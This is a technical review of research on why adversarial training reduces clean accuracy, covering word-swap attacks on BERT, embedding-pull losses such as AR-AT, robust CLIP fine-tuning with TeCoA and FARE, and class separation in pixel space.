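Mao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps with text because text is discrete. An adversarial sentence is one that somebody might write, perhaps with a typo, whereas PGD noise never occurs in photographs. But this can't explain Miyato and colleagues' results, because their shifted embeddings don't correspond to any words. Restricting the shifts to the directions of real words made almost no difference on IMDB (a change of 10 reviews out of 25,000). It helped on some other datasets, cutting the error on short film reviews from 15.84% to 14.24%, but slightly raised the error on DBpedia.

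Discrete changes can also do harm. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained the language model BERT on texts in which one of two attacks had replaced whole words. The first attack chose from synonyms, and the second chose from words to which a language model assigned high probability in that position. The table also includes back-translation, an ordinary data augmentation method that translates a text into German and back.

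| Clean accuracy | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| Back-translation | 93.97% | 85.65% | 96.46% | 90.57% |
| Synonym swaps | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| Language-model swaps | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |

Both attacks produce real words, and the language model's substitutions tend to fit their context better. Yet these substitutions lowered accuracy on all four datasets, while synonym swaps raised it on three. Yoo and Qi think this is probably because the language model often changes the meaning. It might turn "a good film" into "a bad film", which is natural text but a negative review. The example keeps its "positive" training label, so the label conflict arises again, this time because the label is wrong.

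Discreteness doesn't reliably protect image models either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies a network that turns images into discrete codes. After adversarial training on one classification task, the network did well on that task, but its clean performance fell severely when it was part of a larger model used for other tasks. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the training task.

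### Same-class overlap or a weaker attack

In the successful methods, the altered input usually keeps its true class. This suggests that adversarial inputs overlap with clean inputs of the same class, which causes no label conflict and so fits the better clean accuracy. The evidence for this comes mostly from how the attacks work and from the human judges, since the batch statistics, the FID and the t-SNE plot ignore class. Yoo and Qi found that training on synonym swaps brought the sentence embeddings of original and attacked texts closer together for all six attacks they tried, but they reported raw distances without the spread of each class.

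Realistic adversarial examples may also be easier to classify. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class an attack could change with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Reducing the perturbation to that level for only these images raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, without the need for a generator. However, a smaller perturbation also leaves an image closer to its original, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a weaker attack from the effect of closeness to clean data.

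A control experiment by Poursaeed and colleagues suggests that using a weak attack is not enough to preserve clean accuracy. They trained on pixel attacks of at most two steps, with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and clean accuracy still fell by 0.5 points on LSUN and 0.6 on CelebA-HQ. Training on the StyleGAN images had raised it by about as much.

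## Training that pulls adversarial embeddings onto clean ones

A more direct way to get same-class overlap than using realistic attacks is to train with a loss that penalises the distance between the embeddings of an attacked image and its clean original. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) report in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* that a strong penalty lowers clean accuracy, and they attribute the drop to class overlap. This result is unexpected if same-class overlap is harmless.

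### A penalty on distance

Each of their training batches holds 64 clean images and an attacked copy of each. With E for the embedding of a clean image and E′ for that of its attacked copy, the loss is

> [ Σ ℓ(clean) + λ Σ ℓ(attacked) ] / (64 + 64λ) + λ₂ Σ ‖E′ − E‖²

The first part is ordinary classification loss, with λ = 0.3 giving the attacked images less weight. The second part pulls adversarial embeddings toward clean ones, and λ₂ sets the strength of the pull. Na and colleagues apply it just before the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities.

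The bidirectional loss moves the clean and attacked embeddings towards each other. The pivot loss treats the clean embedding as a constant when computing the gradient, so only the attacked embedding moves. The two losses performed similarly on MNIST. Both gave 99.5% clean accuracy, and accuracy under a repeated-step attack was 88.5% with the bidirectional loss and 88.9% with the pivot loss. Without either loss, clean accuracy was 99.6% and accuracy under the same attack was 60.2%.

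In 20-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the pivot loss, increasing λ₂ raised accuracy under a repeated-step attack but lowered clean accuracy. Training diverged when λ₂ was above 0.3. The proposed explanation is that the pull shrinks all embeddings until those of different classes overlap.

They also trained 110-layer networks at the default λ₂ of 0.0001. "Ensemble" training adds attacked images made with other, undefended networks, and "cascade" training adds attacked images made with a network that is already defended.

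| Training attacks | Clean, no pull | Clean, pivot loss | Attacked (4/255), no pull | Attacked, pivot loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3% | 92.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 91.3% | 21.1% | 38.3% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 91.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% |

Na and colleagues explain the drop of about a point in the last two rows differently. They say the added attacks put more embeddings near the decision boundary. When the pivot loss pulls the embeddings of attacked trucks back towards those of clean trucks, it may pull the embeddings of nearby clean birds in the same direction. This resembles the label-conflict argument, except that the embeddings move and the boundary can stay where it is.

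### Does shrinking make classes overlap?

The network can lower the penalty by shrinking its embeddings. Halving every embedding cuts the bidirectional penalty to a quarter without making the network more robust. The pivot loss also encourages shrinking, but less strongly. For two embeddings of equal length R at an angle θ, the slope of the penalty as the network scales its embeddings up is 4R²(1 − cos θ) for the bidirectional loss and half that for the pivot loss.

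But shrinking all distances equally doesn't reduce accuracy, because errors depend on the distance between classes relative to the spread within them, as in the example of two classes on a line. Na and colleagues' explanation therefore holds only if the spread within each class shrinks less than the distance between classes.

Na and colleagues did not measure this at the large values of λ₂ where clean accuracy fell. The measurements they did make suggest the opposite. In a two-dimensional embedding of MNIST, the clusters of clean digits became tighter as the embeddings shrank. On CIFAR-10, the pull lowered both the average score for the true class and its standard deviation, and they concluded that the margin between the true class and the others had improved. The paper's default λ₂ is 3,000 times smaller than the value at which training became unstable, so these results are little evidence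 about the effect of strong pulls.

The divergence is also weak evidence of overlap. In the formula above, λ₂ = 0.3 gives each squared distance 25 times the weight of one clean image's classification loss. A penalty that heavy could destabilise training by making the gradient steps too large, whether or not the embeddings overlap.

Classes can still come to overlap under a pull, by a route that doesn't depend on shrinking. Suppose a network separates trucks from birds with two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first averages +1 for trucks and −1 for birds, and the second +2 and −2. An attacker can't change the first feature but can move the second by 4 towards the other class. If the embedding is the first feature plus w times the second, a stronger pull favours a smaller w:

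| w | Truck average | Spread | Shift under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.24 | 8 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.12 | 2 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The distance between the classes falls to 20% of its original value, but the spread falls only to 45%. This produces the trade-off that Na and colleagues saw, in which robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls. It happens because the network has stopped using its more informative feature, since an attacker can change that feature. Rescaling the embedding would not restore the lost accuracy.

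### The gradient-conflict account

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) give an explanation of the harm to clean accuracy that doesn't depend on embeddings shrinking. Their penalty is the cosine distance between the clean embedding z and the attacked embedding z′. This distance depends only on the angle between the two, so a network can't reduce it by making its embeddings smaller.

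They argue that the pull and the classification loss often push the weights in opposite directions, which they call "gradient conflict". With a plain two-way pull on a ResNet-18, the two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.06, and they conflicted for more than 40% of the parameters. Neither number shows much conflict, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near 0 and would conflict for about half the parameters.

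A further experiment is better evidence. The gradient of the two-way pull has two parts:

> Dist(z′, z) = ½ Dist(z′, z held fixed) + ½ Dist(z′ held fixed, z)

The first part moves the attacked embedding towards the clean one, and the second moves the clean embedding towards the attacked one. Training with only the second part conflicted strongly with the classification loss, while training with only the first largely removed the conflict. This makes sense because the second part pulls clean embeddings towards wherever the attack has pushed the attacked ones.

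Their method, AR-AT, makes three changes to the two-way pull:

- A *stop-gradient* removes the second part. This is the same idea as the pivot loss.
- A *predictor*, a small two-layer network, tries to compute the clean embedding from the attacked one. The penalty then applies to its output, which makes training steadier because attacked embeddings change from one epoch to the next.
- *Split normalisation* gives clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation layers during training. At test time, every image goes through the layers for attacked images, so there is no branch to choose.

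The table shows each combination for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack. The last column is the similarity between the gradient of the pull and the gradient of the classification loss.

| Stop-gradient | Predictor | Split normalisation | Clean | PGD | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 82.93% | 48.89% | 0.06 |
| Yes | – | – | 82.47% | 48.57% | 0.68 |
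| – | Yes | – | 83.49% | 48.22% | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 83.00% | 49.14% | 0.63 |
| – | – | Yes | 84.35% | 51.34% | 0.14 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 85.51% | 51.46% | 0.59 |
| – | Yes | Yes | 84.07% | 50.79% | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 86.29% | 52.40% | 0.52 |

The network with the least gradient conflict had the lowest clean accuracy, so conflict can't be the whole explanation. The stop-gradient helped only in combination with split normalisation. The combination mattered more on CIFAR-100, where adding the stop-gradient to split normalisation raised clean accuracy from 62.41% to 67.04%, while adding it without split normalisation raised it from 60.23% to 61.55%.

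Waseda and colleagues think the stop-gradient does little alone because it also weakens the pull. The clean and attacked embeddings then move further apart, which makes shared normalisation statistics less accurate. Another possible reason is that, with both changes, the clean branch can learn almost like a normally trained network, which gives the attacked embeddings better-separated targets. When the clean layers were used at test time, the full method reached 92.84% clean accuracy, close to that of normal training, but only 1.98% accuracy under PGD.

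The pattern is similar for TRADES, which pulls together the output probabilities for clean and attacked images instead of their embeddings. A version with split normalisation and a stop-gradient, which makes the pull one-way, raised clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at about 48.5%. With the stop-gradient but without split normalisation, clean accuracy was 80.90%. The new version also trains directly on the labels of attacked images, so the one-way pull may not account for the whole gain.

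### More overlap, but not more accuracy

Waseda and colleagues also measured how close the embeddings of clean and attacked images were after training. LBGAT, in the table below, pulls the network's outputs for attacked images towards a separate teacher network's outputs for clean ones.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Cosine similarity, clean to attacked | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |
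| Adversarial training, no pull | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Two-way pull | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |

AR-AT's clean accuracy was about four points higher than plain adversarial training's, but its clean and attacked embeddings were hardly any closer together. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than greater same-class overlap.

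The two-way pull nearly achieved complete overlap. A cosine similarity of 0.9985 corresponds to an angle of about 3 degrees, compared with 19 degrees for AR-AT. Even so, AutoAttack changed the answer for 44% of the images that the network had classified correctly. If attacked embeddings really stay within a few degrees of the clean ones, many clean images must lie within a few degrees of a decision boundary, so the pull has squeezed the classes together as well. (This is only a rough inference, because the similarity is an average and AutoAttack may move embeddings further than the attack used to measure it.)

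Although the classes moved closer together, the network's clean accuracy was less than a point below that of plain adversarial training. This suggests that the spread within classes shrank nearly as much as the distance between them. Waseda and colleagues describe the classes as poorly separated, but their evidence is a UMAP plot. Like t-SNE, UMAP mainly preserves close neighbours, so the plot may not show accurately how far apart the classes are.

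However, the network with the two-way pull also trained on clean images, so plain adversarial training may not be the right comparison. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, which trained on both clean and adversarial images with everything shared and no pull, scored about five points higher on clean accuracy than the network with the pull but had almost no robustness.

### A frozen target

If the clean embeddings change during training, so does the target that the adversarial embeddings are pulled towards. ARREST, one of the methods in Waseda and colleagues' comparison, avoids this by pulling embeddings towards those of a frozen, normally trained network. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 86.63% clean accuracy and 46.14% accuracy under AutoAttack.

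The idea is especially useful for CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "A photo of a truck" and "A photo of a bird", and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity. This "zero-shot" classification works for any list of class names without retraining. Other models take CLIP's image embeddings as input, so a robust replacement for CLIP should change those embeddings as little as possible.

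TeCoA, the first method for making CLIP robust, runs ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet with the caption embeddings held fixed. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed an alternative called FARE, which uses neither labels nor captions. With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original, its loss for an image x is

> max { ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖² : x′ within ε of x }

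PGD searches for the attacked image whose embedding is furthest from the original clean embedding, and training then pulls it back.

FARE needs a frozen target because it has no classification loss. If both embeddings came from the encoder being trained, that encoder could map every image to the same point and the loss would be zero. With a frozen target, that solution has a high loss, because the original embeddings of trucks and birds differ. If the loss is at most r² for every image, each clean image's new embedding is within r of its old one, because the clean image counts as one of its own possible attacked versions. Two images whose original embeddings were D apart are then still at least D − 2r apart.

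This rules out complete collapse but not partial overlap, since r may be large. Minimising squared distance also pulls outputs towards an average of the targets when the encoder can't match them all. Suppose the original embeddings of trucks and birds are at +2 and −2 on a line, and the encoder gives the same output to a group of attacked inputs, 75% of which come from trucks and 25% from birds. The output with the lowest average loss is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, which lies between the two classes even though neither target has moved.

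Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that small movements of the image embedding have a limited effect on its match with any caption t:

> | cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

Here ψ(t) is the caption's embedding. (The full theorem can also divide by the length of the new embedding, whichever gives the tighter limit.) If an embedding moves by 5% of its length, its similarity to each caption changes by at most 0.1. This limit is loose, because the similarity between an ImageNet picture and its own class caption averages only about 0.29. The similarity to the right caption could fall by 0.1 while the similarity to a wrong one rises by 0.1.

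### What fine-tuning costs CLIP

The first comparison uses ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on 13 other image datasets.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | Other collections, clean | Other collections, attacked (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
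| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy was about seven points higher than TeCoA's, and at the larger budget FARE was no less robust. Its clean accuracy was still 12 points lower than the original encoder's.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, found a similar gap at a budget of 4/255. Average clean accuracy across 16 datasets was 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Their method, QT-AFT, keeps FARE's attack on the embedding but also pushes each training image away from a detailed caption, and it reached 51.6%.

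Two papers from 2026 used AutoAttack and ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model, with a budget of 1/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over 14 collections, and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged over 15, including ImageNet. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with an added penalty that keeps the output probabilities close to the original CLIP's.

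| Method | Xing: clean | Xing: attacked | Dong: clean | Dong: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% | 64.90% | – |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 52.62% | 37.62% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 57.36% | 38.09% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 59.67% | 37.18% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties (Xing) | 55.84% | 37.74% | – | – |
| Hierarchical method (Dong) | – | – | 62.14% | 42.72% |

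FARE's clean accuracy is nearly the same in both papers, but its robust accuracy differs by 16 points. The higher figure is closer to Schlarmann and colleagues' own result at this budget, 38.0% on 13 datasets under a two-attack version of AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues trained against two-step PGD attacks, compared with ten steps in the original work, which may have produced a weaker FARE. Their results therefore probably overstate how much robustness one gives up for FARE's clean accuracy.

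Dong and colleagues' method reduced clean accuracy by less than three points. It attacks both broad categories, such as "canine", and specific ones, and arranges them in a curved space suited to hierarchies. It also adjusts the last layer of the text encoder.

In Dong and colleagues' tests, the advantage of the frozen target shrank as the perturbation budget grew. FARE's lead over TeCoA in clean accuracy was 7.1 points at 1/255, 2.0 at 2/255 and 0.3 at 4/255, where both were below 38%. But Schlarmann and colleagues found a lead of 6.9 points at 4/255 with the larger encoder. Model size or training settings may explain the difference.

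### Penalties on embeddings and on scores

Xing and colleagues' AdvFLYP fine-tunes CLIP on a million web images and their captions, using the kind of loss CLIP was pretrained with. This loss trains the model to place each attacked image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Xing and colleagues also added two penalties to the loss and tested them separately.

The feature-level penalty is the sum of two distances from the attacked image's embedding. The first is to the same encoder's embedding of the clean image, which changes during training. The second is to the original encoder's embedding of the *attacked* image. The original encoder is frozen, but the attack may corrupt its embedding too. Neither distance uses FARE's target, the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The logit-level penalty makes the same two comparisons on caption probabilities instead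 of embeddings.

| Added penalty | AdvFLYP: clean | AdvFLYP: attacked | TeCoA: clean | TeCoA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27% | 34.94% | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| Logit-level | 53.86% | 37.40% | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| Feature-level | 57.50% | 35.01% | 52.31% | 32.94% |
| Both | 55.84% | 37.74% | 54.22% | 33.88% |

With AdvFLYP, pulling embeddings together raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness almost unchanged, whereas Na and colleagues found that the pull raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy. In a smaller run with 100,000 pairs, Xing and colleagues removed the comparisons with the encoder's own output for the clean image from both penalties, keeping only those with the original encoder. They report that the removed comparisons matter especially for clean accuracy, which suggests that the pull does more than keep the encoder close to the original CLIP.

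With TeCoA, the logit-level penalty helped clean accuracy more than the feature-level one did, so the clear division between the two penalties did not recur. Xing and colleagues suggest that web images caused this, because attacks on such varied and noisy data can distort embeddings enough to damage the encoder. They didn't test the feature-level penalty with FARE's target, which would have shown whether a clean frozen embedding works better.

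### Class overlap or drift from the captions

CLIP can lose clean accuracy even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose the caption "truck" points at 0 degrees and "bird" at 40, so the boundary between them is at 20. Clean trucks lie between 0 and 15 degrees and clean birds between 25 and 40. If fine-tuning rotates every image embedding by 10 degrees, some trucks move past 20 and are classified as birds. The two groups are still as far apart as before, and a new boundary at 30 degrees would classify every image correctly.

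With frozen captions, a prediction can change only if the image's embedding moves, so the embedding of every clean image that FARE newly misclassifies must have moved. Whole classes may have moved together, in which case a new boundary could recover the accuracy, or they may have moved into each other. Accuracy with the original captions doesn't distinguish these cases, but training a new linear classifier on the robust encoder's clean embeddings would help to do so.

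The size of the drift isn't a reliable guide to harm either, because a short move in the wrong direction can do more harm than a long one in another. In a test with attacked images in the QT-AFT paper, an attack on the class caption left the image's embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the clean embedding and 0.12 to the caption. FARE's attack moved the embedding much further from the clean one, to a similarity of 0.27, but left it closer to the caption, at 0.17.

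Some of the damage from TeCoA looks like recoverable drift. Its loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, so training can change their lengths without affecting classification. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP's embeddings without rescaling them. When Schlarmann and colleagues put robust encoders into LLaVA without retraining anything else, its image-captioning score fell from 115.5 to 98.4 with TeCoA and to 109.9 with FARE, both trained at 2/255. They note that retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model could solve this length problem.

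Other TeCoA results are ambiguous. At a budget of 2/255, its clean accuracy rose by 5 points on ImageNet and fell by 28 on a collection of car models. The car embeddings may have drifted away from captions that were not used in training. Just as plausibly, the embeddings of similar car models may have merged, because training on ImageNet's labels does little to keep them apart.

How much clean accuracy FARE loses depends heavily on the kind of image. At 4/255, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10 but only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, though the datasets share nine of their ten classes. Because the captions are nearly the same, captions lying too close together can't explain the difference. CIFAR-10's images are much smaller, and robust training may discard fine detail that the encoder needs to recognise them. That would mix the classes, as in the two-feature example. A drift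 that affects small images more than large ones would have the same effect on accuracy.

Two results leave open whether adjusting caption embeddings can recover accuracy lost to drift, since changing the text encoder can also displace embeddings that were already in the right place. When Xing and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the image encoder, clean accuracy fell from 55.84% to 53.81%. Dong and colleagues' method, which adjusts one layer of the text encoder, kept more clean accuracy than FARE, but it differs from FARE in too many other ways to attribute the gain to that layer.

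## Whether image classes are already too close in pixel space

Adversarial training requires a network to give every image within the perturbation budget of a training image the same label as that training image. If a photograph of a truck and one of a bird were less than twice the budget apart, some image between them would need both labels, so no network could classify both photographs correctly under attack. If they were less than the budget apart, an attacker could turn the truck photograph into the bird photograph, and a network could be robust on the truck only by misclassifying the clean bird. Robustness would then require some loss of clean accuracy, whatever the embedding looked like.

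### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes are. They define the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, because the attacker's budget limits the same quantity. A dataset is r-separated if images of different classes are at least 2r apart. In such a dataset, an attacker who can move each image by less than r can't make two images of different classes identical.

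| Images | Closest training images of different classes | Budget | Distance divided by budget | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 | 0.224 |

Colour values here run from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is about 0.21 (54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale). Half of that, r, is about 0.105 (27 steps), and the attacker's budget is 0.031 (8 steps). If an attacker moved the two closest images towards each other by the full budget, they would still be 38 steps apart.

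The table leaves out a handful of images that have conflicting labels. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled "one" in one place and "five" in the other, and Restricted ImageNet contains three photographs labelled both "cat" and "dog". No classifier can match both labels, but these images are far too few to explain a drop of several points in clean accuracy.

The way clean accuracy falls as the budget grows is further evidence that colliding classes don't cause the loss. If they did, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 should barely reduce clean accuracy until the budget approached 27 steps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a clean accuracy of 92.20% for normal training, 89.64% at a budget of 2 steps, 86.54% at 4 and 79.57% at 8. Accuracy has already dropped at 2 steps, which is less than a tenth of r.

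### A perfect classifier exists, but nobody can train it

Yang and colleagues prove that for any r-separated data, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate, even under perturbations of up to r. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest image. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 truck by 8 steps, the result is at most 8 steps from a truck and at least 46 from any bird, so the classifier still labels it "truck".

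This classifier needs access to every clean image that could occur, including the test image before the attack. If it has only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and the guarantee no longer covers new images.

To check that a neural network could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained one with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% under attack. Adversarial training without that access gave these results:

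| Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.84% | 93.45% |
| Test images | 83.51% | 43.51% |

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that the trade-off is not inherent, and that current methods generalise badly to new images. It tests this by adding dropout, which switches off random units during training and often improves generalisation. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy only from 85.55% to 86.43%, still far below the 93.81% of normal training. Poor generalisation may well be the problem, but dropout does little to fix it on CIFAR-10.

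Even if a robust classifier exists, learning it may take an unreasonable amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with a family of artificial distributions. Each one has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but the paper argues that learning a robust classifier takes more data.

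### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where even unlimited data would not help. Let the label y be +1 for trucks and −1 for birds. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

> x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise
>
> x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ ~ Normal(mean ηy, standard deviation 1), independently

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 for trucks and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

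An attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of a truck, which changes their mean from +0.03 to −0.03, the mean for birds. This reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a shift of more than 1.

With 1,000 trucks and 1,000 birds, the expected numbers of attacked trucks and clean birds are:

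| Strong feature | Weak features | Clean birds | Attacked trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Bird | 50 | 950 |
| Bird | Bird | 950 | 50 |

Within each row, the attacked trucks and clean birds have identical distributions, so no embedding can separate them. In the first row, answering "truck" classifies 950 attacked trucks correctly and misclassifies 50 clean birds. In the second row, "bird" is the better label. A classifier that gives these answers is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked examples.

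The theorem covers every classifier between these extremes. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

> δ · p / (1 − p)

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. The table shows where the 19 comes from. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy that treats both classes alike can afford to lose 10 clean birds. It does best to lose them all in the first row, by answering "truck" for a fifth of the examples there. That saves a fifth of the 950 attacked trucks, or 190, for a robust accuracy of 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

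This is the label-conflict argument with the overlap built into the inputs. The attacked trucks outnumber the clean birds 19 to 1, so a robust classifier has to misclassify the birds.

### How much the separation of real images proves

Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and so any two classes overlap. They add that the theorem requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, the distance between the class means of each weak feature, whereas the budgets used for images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

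The reply is weaker than it looks, because a finite sample from the constructed distribution would pass the same separation test. In a sample of 50,000 examples drawn with the numbers above, the closest truck and bird would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. They would be this far apart because any two examples can differ in 10,000 weak features, and only the largest difference counts. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes is about seven times the budget. The artificial sample would therefore look much safer than CIFAR-10, even though no classifier could be both highly accurate and highly robust on new examples from the same distribution.

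In a check that supports the same conclusion, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between images with different labels was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both are smaller than with the real labels, but still larger than 0.062, the distance at which perturbations could meet. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for the existing images even with random labels, although nobody could learn to predict random labels for new ones.

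Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only actual images, and that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. But the measurements do show that the images in the dataset don't force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. When an attacked truck image lands among clean birds in a network's embedding, the overlap comes from the network, because the truck and bird images are still well apart in pixel space.

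Human vision is probably better evidence that photographs allow both accuracy and robustness, because people still recognise a truck after a change of 8 steps per colour value. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks rely on fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that gets its last few points of accuracy from such features would lose those points in adversarial training.

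### Images of one class can be further apart than images of two

Park and colleagues object that separation is not enough without clustering, their condition that images of one class lie closer together than images of different classes. They measured both in pixel space, with the same distance as Yang and colleagues:

| Images | Smallest distance between classes | Largest distance within a class | Nearest-neighbour error |
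|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 1.0 | 21.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | 1.0 | 81.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.067 | 1.0 | 95.47% |
| STL-10 | 0.369 | 1.0 | 88.66% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.235 | 1.0 | 78.85% |

The values in the last column of the original table must be error rates, although the column is headed "Test Accuracy". The text discusses them as error rates, and an appendix gives the nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 18.23%, which is 100% minus the table's 81.77%.

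The value of 1.0 within classes is less informative than it seems, because it is the largest possible distance and a class reaches it if any image has a colour value of 0 where another has 1. Almost any collection of photographs would fail the clustering condition under this measure. Failing it also doesn't prove that a classifier will make errors, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for perfect accuracy.

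Nearest-neighbour accuracy is more informative. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour is right 18.23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On STL-10, which also has ten classes, it is right 11.34% of the time. The random-label experiment is consistent with these results. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random ones, so this distance hardly depends on what the images show.

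(The CIFAR-100 figure of 0.067 is doubtful. Under three other distance measures, the same appendix gives a smallest distance of 0, which would mean that two classes contain an identical image. Identical images are at distance 0 under any measure.)

Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is intrinsic to the input space, but this doesn't follow from their results. Their classifier fails on clean images even with no robustness requirement, while the normally trained ResNet-18 in the same paper classifies 92.87% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly from the same pixels. The result also depends on the distance measure. With straight-line distance, nearest-neighbour accuracy is 35.46% on CIFAR-10 and 96.92% on MNIST.

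Park and colleagues' result explains why the perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues is not useful in practice. Distance in pixel space is a poor predictor of a new image's class, so a network has to learn a better space in which to compare images. Park and colleagues therefore measure the same two factors on embeddings and train networks to improve them.

### Blaming perturbations that leave the surface of realistic images

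If the classes are far enough apart in pixel space, the drop in clean accuracy may come from the kind of perturbation used in training. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, blame perturbations that point away from the surface of realistic images. They argue that fitting images perturbed this way distorts the decision boundary and harms clean accuracy.

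The TART method splits each perturbation into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. To estimate the surface, it trains an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. It then varies one entry of the code at a time, rebuilds the image, and records the main direction in which the pixels change. Together, these directions give the tangent space, a flat approximation of the surface around that image.

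On CIFAR-10, the angle between the perturbation and the tangent space ranged from 57 to 81 degrees and averaged 74. At 74 degrees, the part of the perturbation along the surface is only 28% as long as the whole. Such a large angle is not very surprising, because almost any direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a surface with far fewer. A random perturbation would typically make an angle of about 80 degrees with a 100-dimensional surface.

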